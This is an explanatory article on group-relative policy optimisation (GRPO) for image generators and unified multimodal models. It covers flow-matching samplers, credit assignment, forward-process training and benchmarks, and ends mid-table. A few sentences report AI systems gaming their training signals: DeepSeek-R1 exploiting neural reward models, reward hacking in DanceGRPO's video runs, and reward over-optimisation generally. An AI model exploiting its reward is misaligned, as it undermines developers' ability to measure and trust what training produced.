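# Group-relative reinforcement learning for image generation in multimodal models, and the balance between understanding and generation rewards

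## What is group-relative reinforcement learning, and which image models does it train?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for improving a generative model after its ordinary training. The model produces several outputs for one prompt, a scoring procedure scores each one, and the update makes outputs that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 to make a language model better at mathematics. Since 2025, researchers have also applied it to models that generate images. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counted over 200 papers in the work that followed.

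Some of these models only generate images. Others are unified multimodal models, which also answer questions about images, so training can reward them for both tasks. A generation reward scores an image the model has made, and an understanding reward scores its text about an image, usually on whether the answer is correct. A reward for one task can disturb the other, and how much it does so depends a good deal on which parameters the tasks share, which varies widely between model designs.

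### From reward to update

The policy is the model in its role of choosing steps. It assigns a probability to every possible next step, and sampling picks one. In a language model, a step is a token, which is a word or a piece of one. A rollout is one full run from the prompt to the finished output, and the reward is a number that scores that output. A policy gradient method finds the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the sampled steps more probable, then moves them in that direction if the result was good and in the opposite direction if it was bad. This requires the gradient of the step probabilities but not of the reward, so almost anything can serve as a reward, including a program that checks an answer or a person's vote.

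Training on raw rewards is noisy because a score of 0.8 is good for a hard prompt but poor for an easy one. Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, trace the usual remedy from REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm with high variance, to actor-critic methods, which train a second network alongside the policy. This network, the value model, predicts the reward, and the update uses the difference between the actual and predicted rewards. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO; Schulman and colleagues, 2017) adds a limit on how far an update can usefully go. It became the common choice for training language models on human feedback.

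GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far each update can move the policy, but drops the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) gives two reasons. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so training it takes substantial extra memory for weights, gradients and optimiser state. It is also hard to train well, because it has to make an accurate prediction at every token, while a language model's output usually gets a single score at its last token. GRPO replaces the value model's prediction with the average reward of several outputs sampled for the same question. It therefore needs several rollouts per prompt. In the basic version, every step of an output also gets the same score.

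### The objective, term by term

For each prompt, the current model produces a group of *G* outputs, which earn rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. The advantage of output *i* is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model draws four images for one prompt and they earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. This standard deviation is the square root of the sum of squared deviations divided by the number of outputs, *G*, as in the formula in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Code that divides by *G* − 1 instead would give advantages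 of about ±1.16 for the lowest and highest rewards.

This step keeps only how each reward compares with the others in its group. Rewards of 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58 give the same four advantages as evenly spaced rewards that are much further apart, so a group of nearly identical images changes the model as much as a group with real differences. If the small differences are scoring errors, the model is updated in an arbitrary direction. When all the rewards are equal, the group provides no information about which output to prefer.

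The full objective, which training maximises, is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(C_{i,t}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

where *T*ᵢ is the number of steps in output *i*, and *C* is a clipped term for each step that depends on the advantage and the importance ratio, ρ. This ratio is the probability that the updated model assigns to a sampled step, divided by the probability that the old model assigned to it, the old model being the one that did the sampling. If a step had probability 0.10 when the old model took it and has 0.15 now, the ratio is 1.5.

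*C* is the smaller of an unclipped and a clipped product. The unclipped product is the ratio times the advantage. The clipped product is calculated in the same way, but with any ratio below 1 − ε raised to 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε lowered to 1 + ε. Clipping limits how much a change in the ratio can raise the objective. With ε = 0.2, the best of the four images, whose advantage is 1.34, has an unclipped product of 2.01 and a clipped product of 1.61 at a ratio of 1.5. The objective uses the smaller value, which stays at 1.61 however much further the ratio rises, so the gradient is zero. For the worst image, once the ratio has fallen below 0.8, making the step less likely doesn't raise the objective further. Clipping still allows corrections. If the ratio of a bad step has risen to 1.5, the minimum is the unclipped product, −2.01, and the gradient still pushes the step's probability down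 at full strength. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes the case where the updated and old models are identical, so the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect whatever ε is.

The KL penalty discourages the updated model from moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues estimate the penalty at each token as *k* − log *k* − 1, where *k* is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the updated model's. This is zero where the two models agree and about 0.19 where the updated model is twice as likely to produce the token. The weight β sets how much the penalty counts. PPO for language models includes the penalty in the reward at each token. GRPO instead subtracts it in the objective, so the advantages are based only on comparing rewards.

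The old model and the reference model are easy to confuse. Liu, He and Li print the reference model in the denominator of the importance ratio, where the original objective has the old model. The difference matters in practice because training updates the old model with every batch of samples but may keep the reference model fixed for hundreds of steps.

### From mathematics to images

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 answers to each and setting β to 0.04. A trained reward model still scored the answers. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

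GRPO became widely known a year later through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO without any supervised fine-tuning, using only rule-based rewards for the final answer and the format. Training used 16 outputs per question and raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 updates. By the last update, the model had already changed 15 times since generating the samples, so the importance ratio had to correct for the difference. For the first reinforcement learning stage of the main R1 model, the team set ε to 10, a very loose limit, because they found that a low value cut off the gradient for many tokens, although a high one could make training unstable.

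Later work has kept the group comparison but changed much of the rest. For example, the language-model training in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant called DAPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. The training also omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration.

GRPO requires only that a model generate its output through a sequence of random steps, with a probability for each step. Several types of image generator meet this requirement, some more easily than others.

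#### Flow-matching generators

A flow-matching model makes an image by moving noise towards data along a learned velocity field. In the version called rectified flow, training takes a real image *x*₀ and a sample of pure noise *x*₁ and mixes them along a straight line:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

The velocity along that line is *x*₁ − *x*₀, and the network learns to predict it from the mixture, the time *t* and the text prompt, with squared error as the loss. To generate an image, the sampler starts from fresh noise at *t* = 1 and takes small steps against the predicted velocity, recomputing the velocity after each one, until it reaches *t* = 0. The steps are small because many different images could have produced the same noisy mixture, so the network's best prediction is an average over them. If the prediction were exact, one step would be enough. Some papers reverse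 the direction of time, with noise at *t* = 0.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 is the usual test bed. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* lists a Medium version with 2.5 billion parameters and a Large one with 8.1 billion. The design is based on *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), which runs the flow in the compressed space of an autoencoder and gives text and image tokens separate weights, so that the two kinds of token interact only in the attention operation. Three frozen text encoders process the prompt. The largest, T5-XXL, has 4.7 billion parameters according to *oboro* (2025), more than the Medium generator itself. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was the first to apply GRPO to this family, with Medium as the policy. These models can't answer questions, so they have no understanding ability that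 an image reward could damage.

#### Fully autoregressive unified models

An autoregressive image model generates an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, as a language model generates text. DeepSeek's Janus-Pro (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do this. Its tokeniser represents a 384-by-384-pixel image as 576 tokens, one for each 16-by-16 patch, from a vocabulary of 16,384 codes. The language model generates these tokens one after another, and a decoder turns them into pixels.

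Janus-Pro uses one whole transformer, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, for both understanding and generation, but it processes images separately for each task. To answer a question about a picture, it uses an encoder called SigLIP to extract the picture's meaning, while generation uses the tokeniser. Each route has its own adaptor into the transformer, and image tokens have their own prediction head. Chen and colleagues adopted this split because the two tasks need different representations and a single encoder tends to hurt understanding. The transformer is still shared, so a GRPO update that improves drawing also changes the weights used to answer questions.

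#### Autoregressive text joined to flow-matching images

Bagel, a model from ByteDance, writes text token by token and generates images by rectified flow within one network. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, built it by duplicating all the trainable parameters of a language model, Qwen2.5. One copy processes text and the images the model reads, while the other processes the images it is generating. Bagel has 14 billion parameters, of which 7 billion are active for any token.

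The two copies share no transformer weights after that starting point, but they share the self-attention operation at every layer. Image generation can therefore use the whole prompt and any text the model wrote beforehand. Because the understanding copy processes the prompt, the gradient of an image reward can reach that copy's weights through attention unless the trainer freezes them.

Deng and colleagues chose full duplication after comparing three designs at 1.5 billion parameters, with the same data and the same computation per token. The fully duplicated model beat both a single shared transformer and a variant that duplicated only the feed-forward layers, most clearly on image generation. They suggest that the understanding and generation objectives may favour different parameter values. Extra capacity could also explain the result, but the partly duplicated variant also had roughly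 twice the parameters of the shared transformer and still did worse than the fully duplicated model.

#### Composites

The last design connects a pretrained language model to a pretrained image generator. *UniWorld-V1* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) connects Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, to FLUX, a flow-matching generator. A small network converts Qwen2.5-VL's internal representations into the form that FLUX normally receives from a text encoder. Lin and colleagues could not train an effective generator on the language model's outputs alone, so they added image features from SigLIP. This difficulty is consistent with Deng and colleagues' general objection to such designs, that information gets lost in the link between the two parts.

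UniWorld-V1 generates images using representations from a language model whose weights stayed frozen throughout training. Training updated the connector first, then the image branch of FLUX. UniWorld-V1 therefore gets the same scores as MetaQuery-XL, an earlier composite with the same base model, on two tests of image understanding, with 83.5 on MMBench and 58.6 on MMMU. An image reward applied to the generator half of such a model can neither worsen nor improve its question answering.

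Terms for these designs vary. In *Co-Reinforcement Learning for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Jiang, Si and colleagues (2025) apply GRPO to Janus-Pro and contrast "fully autoregressive" models with those that combine autoregression and diffusion. The second group also includes models that use flow matching.

### The benchmarks

*GenEval* (Ghosh, 2023) uses object detectors to check whether a picture contains the right objects, in the right number, colours and positions. It has 553 short prompts in six categories. DPG-Bench, which *ELLA* (2024) introduced, has 1,065 long, detailed prompts and scores each picture by the answers to a series of questions about it. *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 prompts that require knowledge of culture, space and time, or natural science to draw correctly. MMMU and MMT-Bench test understanding. MMMU asks college-level questions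 that combine text and images across many disciplines, and MMT-Bench asks multiple-choice questions over a wide range of visual tasks. The usual measure for both is the share of correct answers, also called VQA (visual question answering) accuracy.

Image benchmarks rank models differently. In the results that Jiang and colleagues collect, the larger Janus-Pro beats Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on GenEval (0.80 to 0.74) but loses to it on WISE (0.35 to 0.42). GenEval scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with the image model. UniWorld-V1's score rose from 0.79 to 0.84 when a language model rewrote the prompts. Strong systems now score so close to the maximum that GenEval can barely distinguish them. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95%. *RAISE* (2026) reached 0.94 without any training, by checking and refining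 images during generation.

### Why images are harder than mathematics

Because mathematics problems have answer keys, the DeepSeek-R1 team could use a program to check final answers. They avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen the model being trained exploit such rewards during large-scale training. They needed a model of human preference for general helpfulness, but used it only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

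Image training rarely has an answer key. There is none for "a cosy kitchen at dusk", for example, so the reward has to come from a substitute: an object detector, a model of human preferences, or a vision-language model acting as judge. In *AlphaGRPO*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that such a judge can miss a clear failure. They took one image that failed the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it" and one that satisfied it, and asked a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, for a quality score. Both got 0.848. In a GRPO group, the two images would have had equal advantages, so training would have favoured the failure as much as the success. When the researchers instead asked the same model whether the tree partially hid the bench, and used its probability of answering yes as the score, the failed image got 0.592 and the successful one 0.914. This is only one pair of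 images, but it shows that the wording of the question can determine whether there is any signal to learn from. Substitute rewards are also prone to over-optimisation, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

The reward also comes only at the end. Liu, He and Li stress this as a difficulty for images, because every step of a flow-matching model receives the same advantage even though the early steps settle the layout and the late ones refine detail. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model, was also rewarded only for its finished answer. But intermediate steps are harder to score in image generation, because a half-finished image is mostly noise, which a scorer built for finished pictures cannot judge directly. The steps of an unfinished proof are readable text, and Shao and colleagues describe a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step.

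Generating the samples also takes a lot of computation. An image takes dozens or hundreds of passes through the network, each of which recomputes the entire picture, and every prompt needs a group of images. Liu, Liu and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium runs 40 steps by default, so a group of 16 would take 640 passes before a single update. They cut training samples to 10 steps each, accepting rougher pictures, and kept 40 steps for actual use. Liu, He and Li say that sampling images takes far more computation than sampling from language models. That is a fair comparison with DeepSeekMath, whose answers stopped at 1,024 tokens, but it is less obvious for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose answers could run to 32,768 tokens and later 65,536.

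Unlike autoregressive models, flow-matching models also need randomness added to their sampling steps before GRPO can train them. Their standard sampler is deterministic after the starting noise, so GRPO has no usable step probabilities to compare.

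## How does GRPO train a model that draws by removing noise?

GRPO needs a chain of random steps, and researchers had found one in image generation before GRPO existed. In 2023, Black and colleagues presented DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), which treats noise removal as a Markov decision process, the standard description of a problem in which an agent makes a series of choices. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which brought GRPO to flow-matching models in 2025, both use this description.

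The state is the prompt, the current time *t* and the partly denoised image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, which becomes part of the next state. The reward is zero until the last step, when a scorer rates the finished image. Each denoising step thus corresponds to one token of a written answer, and the GRPO objective stays the same.

Older diffusion models fit this scheme easily because their samplers can add a little new noise at every step. The usual flow-matching sampler adds none, so a half-finished image can continue in only one way and GRPO has no alternatives to explore. This sampler also doesn't provide the step probabilities that GRPO needs. Computing the density of an image under a deterministic flow is possible in principle, but it takes a lot of computation to estimate how much the velocity field spreads or squeezes nearby points.

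### Adding noise without changing the distribution

Flow-GRPO keeps the trained network and changes the sampler. The deterministic sampler follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), d*x* = *v* d*t*, where *v* is the velocity. Liu and colleagues replace the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds random noise of strength σ at every moment. Noise alone would spread the images out, giving the network inputs unlike those it saw in training. The SDE therefore uses a different drift, the non-random part of the motion, to keep the distribution of images at each time (the marginal distribution) the same as under the ODE.

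The Fokker–Planck equation gives the right drift. If points move with drift *f* and noise σ, their density *p* changes as

$$\partial_t p=-\nabla\cdot(f\,p)+\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\,\nabla^2 p$$

Under the ODE, the density changes by −∇·(*v p*) alone. Since ∇²*p* equals ∇·(*p* ∇log *p*), the two match when *f* = *v* + ½σ²∇log *p*. That drift is for time running from data to noise. Generation runs the other way, and a known result on reversing random processes subtracts σ²∇log *p*, which leaves

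$$dx_t=\Big(v_t-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\Big)dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

The score, ∇log *p*, points towards more probable images. Time decreases during generation, so the extra term pulls the image towards them and offsets the spreading.

Rectified flow supplies the score at no extra cost. The velocity is the network's estimate of *x*₁ − *x*₀, noise minus data. Adding (1 − *t*) times that velocity to the current mixture cancels the data and leaves an estimate of the noise *x*₁. The score is this estimate divided by −*t*. Substituting it and taking a finite step of size *h* gives the sampler's update:

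$$x_{t-h}=x_t-\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]h+\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

Papers usually write Δ*t* in place of *h*. Δ*t* is negative when time runs from 1 to 0, so its absolute value goes under the square root.

Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian distribution. The network determines the mean, and the sampler's settings fix the standard deviation at σ√*h*. The importance ratio is therefore a ratio of two Gaussian densities instead of two token probabilities.

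Liu and colleagues set σ to *a*√(*t*/(1 − *t*)), with *a* = 0.7. σ is then 2.1 at *t* = 0.9, 0.7 at *t* = 0.5 and about 0.23 at *t* = 0.1, so most of the randomness comes early in sampling. The formula has no finite value at *t* = 1, so code has to substitute a finite value for the first step.

### One step in numbers

Suppose the whole image is a single number, *x* = 0.6, at *t* = 0.5. The step size is 0.1, and the old model predicts a velocity of 0.4. A deterministic step would always move *x* to 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.56.

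For the random step, σ is 0.7 and the noise estimate is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The correction term is 0.49 × 0.8 = 0.392. Adding the velocity gives 0.792, so the mean of the next value is 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.792 = 0.521. The standard deviation is 0.7 × √0.1 = 0.221. If ε is 1, the next value is 0.742.

If the finished image earns an above-average reward, training should make 0.742 more likely. The network can do this only by moving the mean. Lowering the predicted velocity from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the mean to 0.546, and the ratio becomes

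$$\rho=\exp\!\left(\frac{(0.742-0.521)^2-(0.742-0.546)^2}{2\times 0.049}\right)\approx 1.11$$

If ε had been −1, the sampler would have produced 0.299, and the same change in velocity would have given a ratio of 0.89. A real image has many thousands of such numbers, and their densities are multiplied together.

The trained model and the reference model have Gaussians with the same variance, so the KL penalty is the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance. If the reference model also predicts 0.4, the penalty is about 0.006.

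### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 24 GPUs with groups of 24 images at 512-by-512 resolution. They froze the original weights and trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to those weights. The rise from 63% to 95% on GenEval came mostly from skills the base model lacked. Its score for positioning objects relative to each other rose from 0.24 to 0.99, and its counting score rose from 0.50 to 0.95. After training, its weakest skill was giving each of two objects the right colour, at 0.86. A separate run rewarded the model for writing requested words inside the picture and raised its accuracy from 59% to 92%.

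Flow-GRPO outperformed fine-tuning on the best image in each group, weighting images by reward, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse images. It also outperformed the versions of these methods that kept collecting new images during training.

Training ran more than four times as fast when the sampler used 10 steps instead of 40, with no loss in final reward. Images from the random sampler look the same as those from the deterministic one at 40 steps, but at 10 their colours drift and details blur. GRPO can still learn from these images because it only compares them with others made in the same way. Cutting further to five steps gave no consistent gain and sometimes slowed training.

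The noise level, *a*, also affects training. In the text-rendering task, *a* = 0.1 produced too little variety and learning was slow. Raising it to 0.7 sped up learning, and 1.0 was no better. Levels above 1.0 ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed.

Flow-GRPO's code differs from the published formula in one detail. According to *CANDOR* (2026), it subtracts the group's mean reward from each image's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the whole batch rather than the group. A group of nearly identical images therefore changes the model only a little.

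#### New skill or better odds

Liu and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to new cases. Training on 60 object classes raised the model's GenEval score on 20 unseen classes from 0.64 to 0.90. Training it to draw two to four objects raised its accuracy at drawing five or six from 0.13 to 0.48.

These scores don't show whether the model had learned something new or had become more reliable at what it could already do. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) distinguished between these by generating 32 images per prompt with both the base model and the released Flow-GRPO model, using prompts not in the training set. They counted an image as correct only if it met every part of the prompt exactly.

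Training mainly made the model more likely to succeed on prompts it could already solve some of the time. For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, the base model solved 347 of 353 prompts at least once in 32 attempts. The trained model was as likely to succeed with one image as the base model was with 4 to 10.

On spatial relations, by contrast, the base model got 16% of images right and the trained model 94%. The base model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 relation prompts, while the trained model succeeded on them 93% of the time. Even with 128 attempts, the base model did not match the trained model with one.

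Zhang and Liu explain this by a fault that the base model showed on many prompts. It could often draw both objects, but the word specifying their arrangement had little effect on the image. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, learning from successes on some prompts could correct the fault on others. Spatial relations also made up 41% of the prompts sampled in training, so there were many opportunities to make this correction.

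In their own training runs, which held out 20 object classes, training on up to 26,000 samples helped about as much as one extra attempt per prompt. After 44,000 to 78,000 samples on relations, the model began to solve prompts that the base model had failed, first with objects it had trained on and later with held-out ones. The strong results on unseen objects therefore probably depend on long training as well as on the method.

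For some uses, training may be unnecessary. Generating eight images with the base model and keeping the one the GenEval judge scored highest recovered 90% of training's gain on the five skills other than relations, but 41% on relations. However, this selection takes eight times as much computation for every picture, while training is done once.

The analysis also points to a limit of the Gaussian policy. A flow-matching model trained this way controls only the mean of each step, so, unlike a language model, it can't learn to sample more randomly on a prompt where every attempt fails.

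### DanceGRPO

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached much the same solution in *DanceGRPO* in the same month, May 2025, and also present theirs as the first. They derive random samplers for both older diffusion models and rectified flow, and apply the method to video as well as images.

DanceGRPO starts all the images in a group from the same noise, because separate starting noise led to unstable training and reward hacking in video generation. The images in a group then differ only because of the noise added during denoising. DanceGRPO trains on only a subset of the denoising steps, and by default it omits the KL penalty, which made little difference in its experiments.

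On Stable Diffusion v1.4, GRPO training raised the HPS-v2.1 score, which predicts human preferences, from 0.239 to 0.365, while DDPO, an earlier policy-gradient method, reached 0.297. This comparison favors GRPO, although the score was also the training reward. On FLUX, training on HPS-v2.1 alone lowered the GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding a second reward for how well the image matches the prompt raised it to 0.687.

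### Which steps deserve the credit?

Both methods give every denoising step the same advantage, based on the finished image, so poor detail added in the last steps also counts against the earlier steps that set a good layout.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, estimated how often the shared advantage misjudges a single step. Over 400 prompts, they compared the final rewards with ratings from a preference model built for unfinished images. They found that 37% of the steps rated better belonged to the image with the worse final reward, and 44% of the steps rated worse belonged to the image with the better one. The paper rounds this to about half. The preference model's ratings may themselves be wrong, but the estimate suggests that the shared advantage is a weak guide to any single step.

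#### Fewer random steps

One remedy is to add noise at only a few steps. *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses the random sampler inside a window of four consecutive steps out of 25 and the deterministic one everywhere else, and it trains the model only on those four steps. The window starts at the noisy end and moves one step towards the clean end every 25 training iterations.

MixGRPO also starts each group from shared noise, so the images in a group are identical until the window begins. Any difference in their rewards must come from the window's four steps, so MixGRPO can correctly assign credit to those steps as a group, though not to each one separately.

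On FLUX, this cut the time per iteration from DanceGRPO's 291 seconds to about 150. The score on ImageReward, another preference model, rose from 1.088 to 1.645, compared with 1.436 for DanceGRPO. The time saving comes from training 4 steps instead of 14. DanceGRPO is just as fast when it trains only 4, but its ImageReward score then drops to 1.335 or lower. This suggests that confining the noise accounts for much of MixGRPO's advantage in quality.

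Deterministic steps can also use faster solvers. MixGRPO-Flash cuts an iteration to as little as 83 seconds by taking larger steps after the window. Larger steps before the window damage the images because the added noise amplifies the solver's errors. Flow-GRPO-Fast, a variant released with Flow-GRPO's code, also restricts the added noise, using it at only one or two steps per image.

*E-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the steps by their entropy, a measure of how random each step is. The entropy of a Gaussian step depends only on σ²*h*. With the settings in the worked example, the standard deviation of a step is about 0.66 at *t* = 0.9 and 0.07 at *t* = 0.1. Noise added late hardly changes the picture, so the reward model's scores don't reliably distinguish the results. In a test with 16 steps, training on the first eight worked better than training on all 16.

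E-GRPO still trains some of the later steps, but merges several into one long random step so that the images differ enough to compare. On FLUX, with HPS as the only reward, it reached an HPS score of 0.391, against 0.378 for MixGRPO and 0.353 for DanceGRPO. Its CLIP score, which measures how well the image matches the prompt, fell from the base model's 0.388 to 0.355. The other methods' CLIP scores also fell, so better credit assignment did not prevent this side effect of training on a narrow reward.

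#### Chunks of steps

Luo and colleagues' own method, GCPO, keeps the shared advantage but changes the importance ratio. To smooth out erratic updates, it groups consecutive steps into chunks and gives each chunk one ratio, the geometric mean of its steps' ratios. If two steps have ratios of 1.3 and 0.9, the chunk's ratio is about 1.08. With a clipping limit of 0.2, the first step alone would exceed the limit for a good image, but the chunk is well within it. GCPO sets the chunk boundaries by how fast the image is changing, so that steps with similar rates of change stay together.

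GCPO's measured benefit over DanceGRPO is small. On FLUX, the score on HPSv3, a newer preference model, rose from 13.80 to 15.08 with DanceGRPO and to 15.24 with GCPO. Using fixed chunks of four steps gave 15.08, the same as DanceGRPO. In a user study with only 40 prompts, people chose among one DanceGRPO image and two GCPO images. They picked a GCPO image 72.5% of the time, compared with the 67% expected by chance.

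#### A reward for every step

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, address the problem by estimating how much each step improved the image. After every random step, they finish the image with the deterministic sampler and score the result. The step's reward is this score minus the score of the image finished the same way from before the step. GRPO then compares these rewards across the group, one step at a time. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* also rewards each step's improvement.

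These scores showed that with Flow-GRPO's noise setting of *a* = 0.7, one of the last steps made nearly every image worse, leaving almost no good examples to reinforce. DenseGRPO therefore adjusts the noise separately for each step, raising it while gains and losses are balanced and lowering it when they are not.

With PickScore, a preference model, as the reward, DenseGRPO scored 24.64 and Flow-GRPO scored 23.31. DenseGRPO also did better on GenEval (0.97 to 0.95) and text rendering (95% to 92%). Finishing the extra pictures takes a lot of compute, however. Twenty training steps took 19 GPU hours with full completions and 11 with a rough one-step completion, but the rough version did worse than Flow-GRPO. In the GenEval run, a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 for the base model to 3.83 with DenseGRPO and 4.01 with Flow-GRPO.

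*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists another variant, TempFlow-GRPO, with a GenEval score of 0.97 after 3,800 training steps, compared with 0.95 after 5,600 for Flow-GRPO. Because both scores are so close to the maximum, the difference in training steps is more informative than the difference in score.

### Training on the forward process

All the methods so far train on the reverse process, the path from noise to image. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains on the forward process, from image to noise. It generates a group of images with any sampler, scores them, and keeps only the finished images. It then adds fresh noise to these images and trains the network to predict the velocity, as in ordinary flow matching. This requires no step probabilities, importance ratios or random sampler.

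The reward enters through the loss. DiffusionNFT first subtracts the group's mean reward, then rescales and clips the result to give each image a value *r* between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. The loss is

$$r\,\lVert v^{+}-v\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v^{-}-v\rVert^2$$

where *v* is the true velocity for that image and noise. The two predictions are mixtures of the old model and the one in training, *v*⁺ = (1 − β)*v*_old + β*v*_θ and *v*⁻ = (1 + β)*v*_old − β*v*_θ. Here β sets the strength of the update and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.

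With β = 1, the loss for a single noisy image is lowest when

$$v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}+(2r-1)(v-v_{\text{old}})$$

For the best images, *r* is 1 and the network learns the true velocity, as in supervised training. For an average image, it keeps its old prediction. For the worst, it moves the same distance in the opposite direction. Without this negative part, rewards collapsed almost at once.

DiffusionNFT also works without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Without guidance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.24 on GenEval. DiffusionNFT raised that score to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, whereas Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95 with guidance. Across four tasks, Zheng and colleagues found that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in actual training time.

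DiffusionNFT's lead over newer GRPO variants is less clear. In Li and colleagues' comparison on the same base model, it scored lower on HPS-v2.1 (0.313, against 0.342 for MixGRPO and 0.331 for Flow-GRPO) but slightly higher than both on ImageReward. Each team found its own method better overall, using different rewards and settings. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) has since extended the forward-process approach to generators that can draw an image in very few steps because they predict an average velocity over a longer stretch of time.

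### Use in production models

Developers of large image models have adopted GRPO alongside methods that need less compute. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, describes using DPO for most of the model's preference training and then Flow-GRPO for a smaller round of refinement. DPO can learn from a fixed set of image pairs, while GRPO has to generate and score new groups throughout training, so the saving in compute is reason enough to do most of the training with DPO first.

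Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent, have also used MixGRPO at a much larger scale, training the 80-billion-parameter HunyuanImage-3.0 on 512 GPUs. They report that training remained stable and kept its efficiency gains at that size, and they had people compare the results in blind tests. They also applied the method to the video model HunyuanVideo-1.5, where training was more stable than with Flow-GRPO and rewards rose further.

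## How does GRPO train a model that writes tokens before or while it draws?

An autoregressive image model samples image tokens as a language model samples words, so GRPO doesn't need the extra noise it requires for flow matching. The importance ratio is therefore still a ratio of two token probabilities, and the advantage, clipping and KL penalty are the same as for text. The only added step is decoding the finished tokens into pixels so that a reward model can score the image.

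*SimpleAR* (2025) was an early example, adding a GRPO stage after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. *AR-GRPO* (2025), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, applied GRPO to two versions of the autoregressive model LlamaGen, one that draws from a text prompt and one that draws from a class label. It rewarded visual quality, realism and how well the image matched the request, and both versions improved.

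Scoring the decoded picture can also correct a mismatch between the model and its decoder. In *X-Omni* (2025), a fixed diffusion model decodes the tokens. The tokens it was trained on differ somewhat from those the autoregressive model generates, and errors build up along the sequence. Next-token training misses this problem because it never involves the decoded picture, whereas GRPO can use the picture's score to steer the model towards sequences that the decoder renders well.

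### A written plan before the picture

A unified model can also write a plan before it draws. In *T2I-R1*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro to write the plan and draw the image, using one reward for both. Janus-Pro can't switch from text to images by itself, so the training program runs it twice. The first run produces the plan, which is a written description of the intended image. The second takes the prompt, the plan and a marker that starts an image, and produces the image tokens.

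A human-preference model, an object detector and a model that answers questions about images each score the finished image. The reward is the average of these three scores, and the plan gets no score of its own. GRPO compares the images in the group and applies each image's advantage to every token in both the image and its plan. The loss is averaged over all tokens in the group, which keeps very long plans from skewing training.

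Jiang and colleagues compared training only the plan, only the image tokens, or both. The colour and texture scores below come from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts that combine several objects and attributes. The culture and science scores come from WISE. The last column measures how much the images for a single prompt vary.

| What GRPO trained | Colour | Texture | Culture | Science | Diversity |
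|---|---|---|---|---|---|
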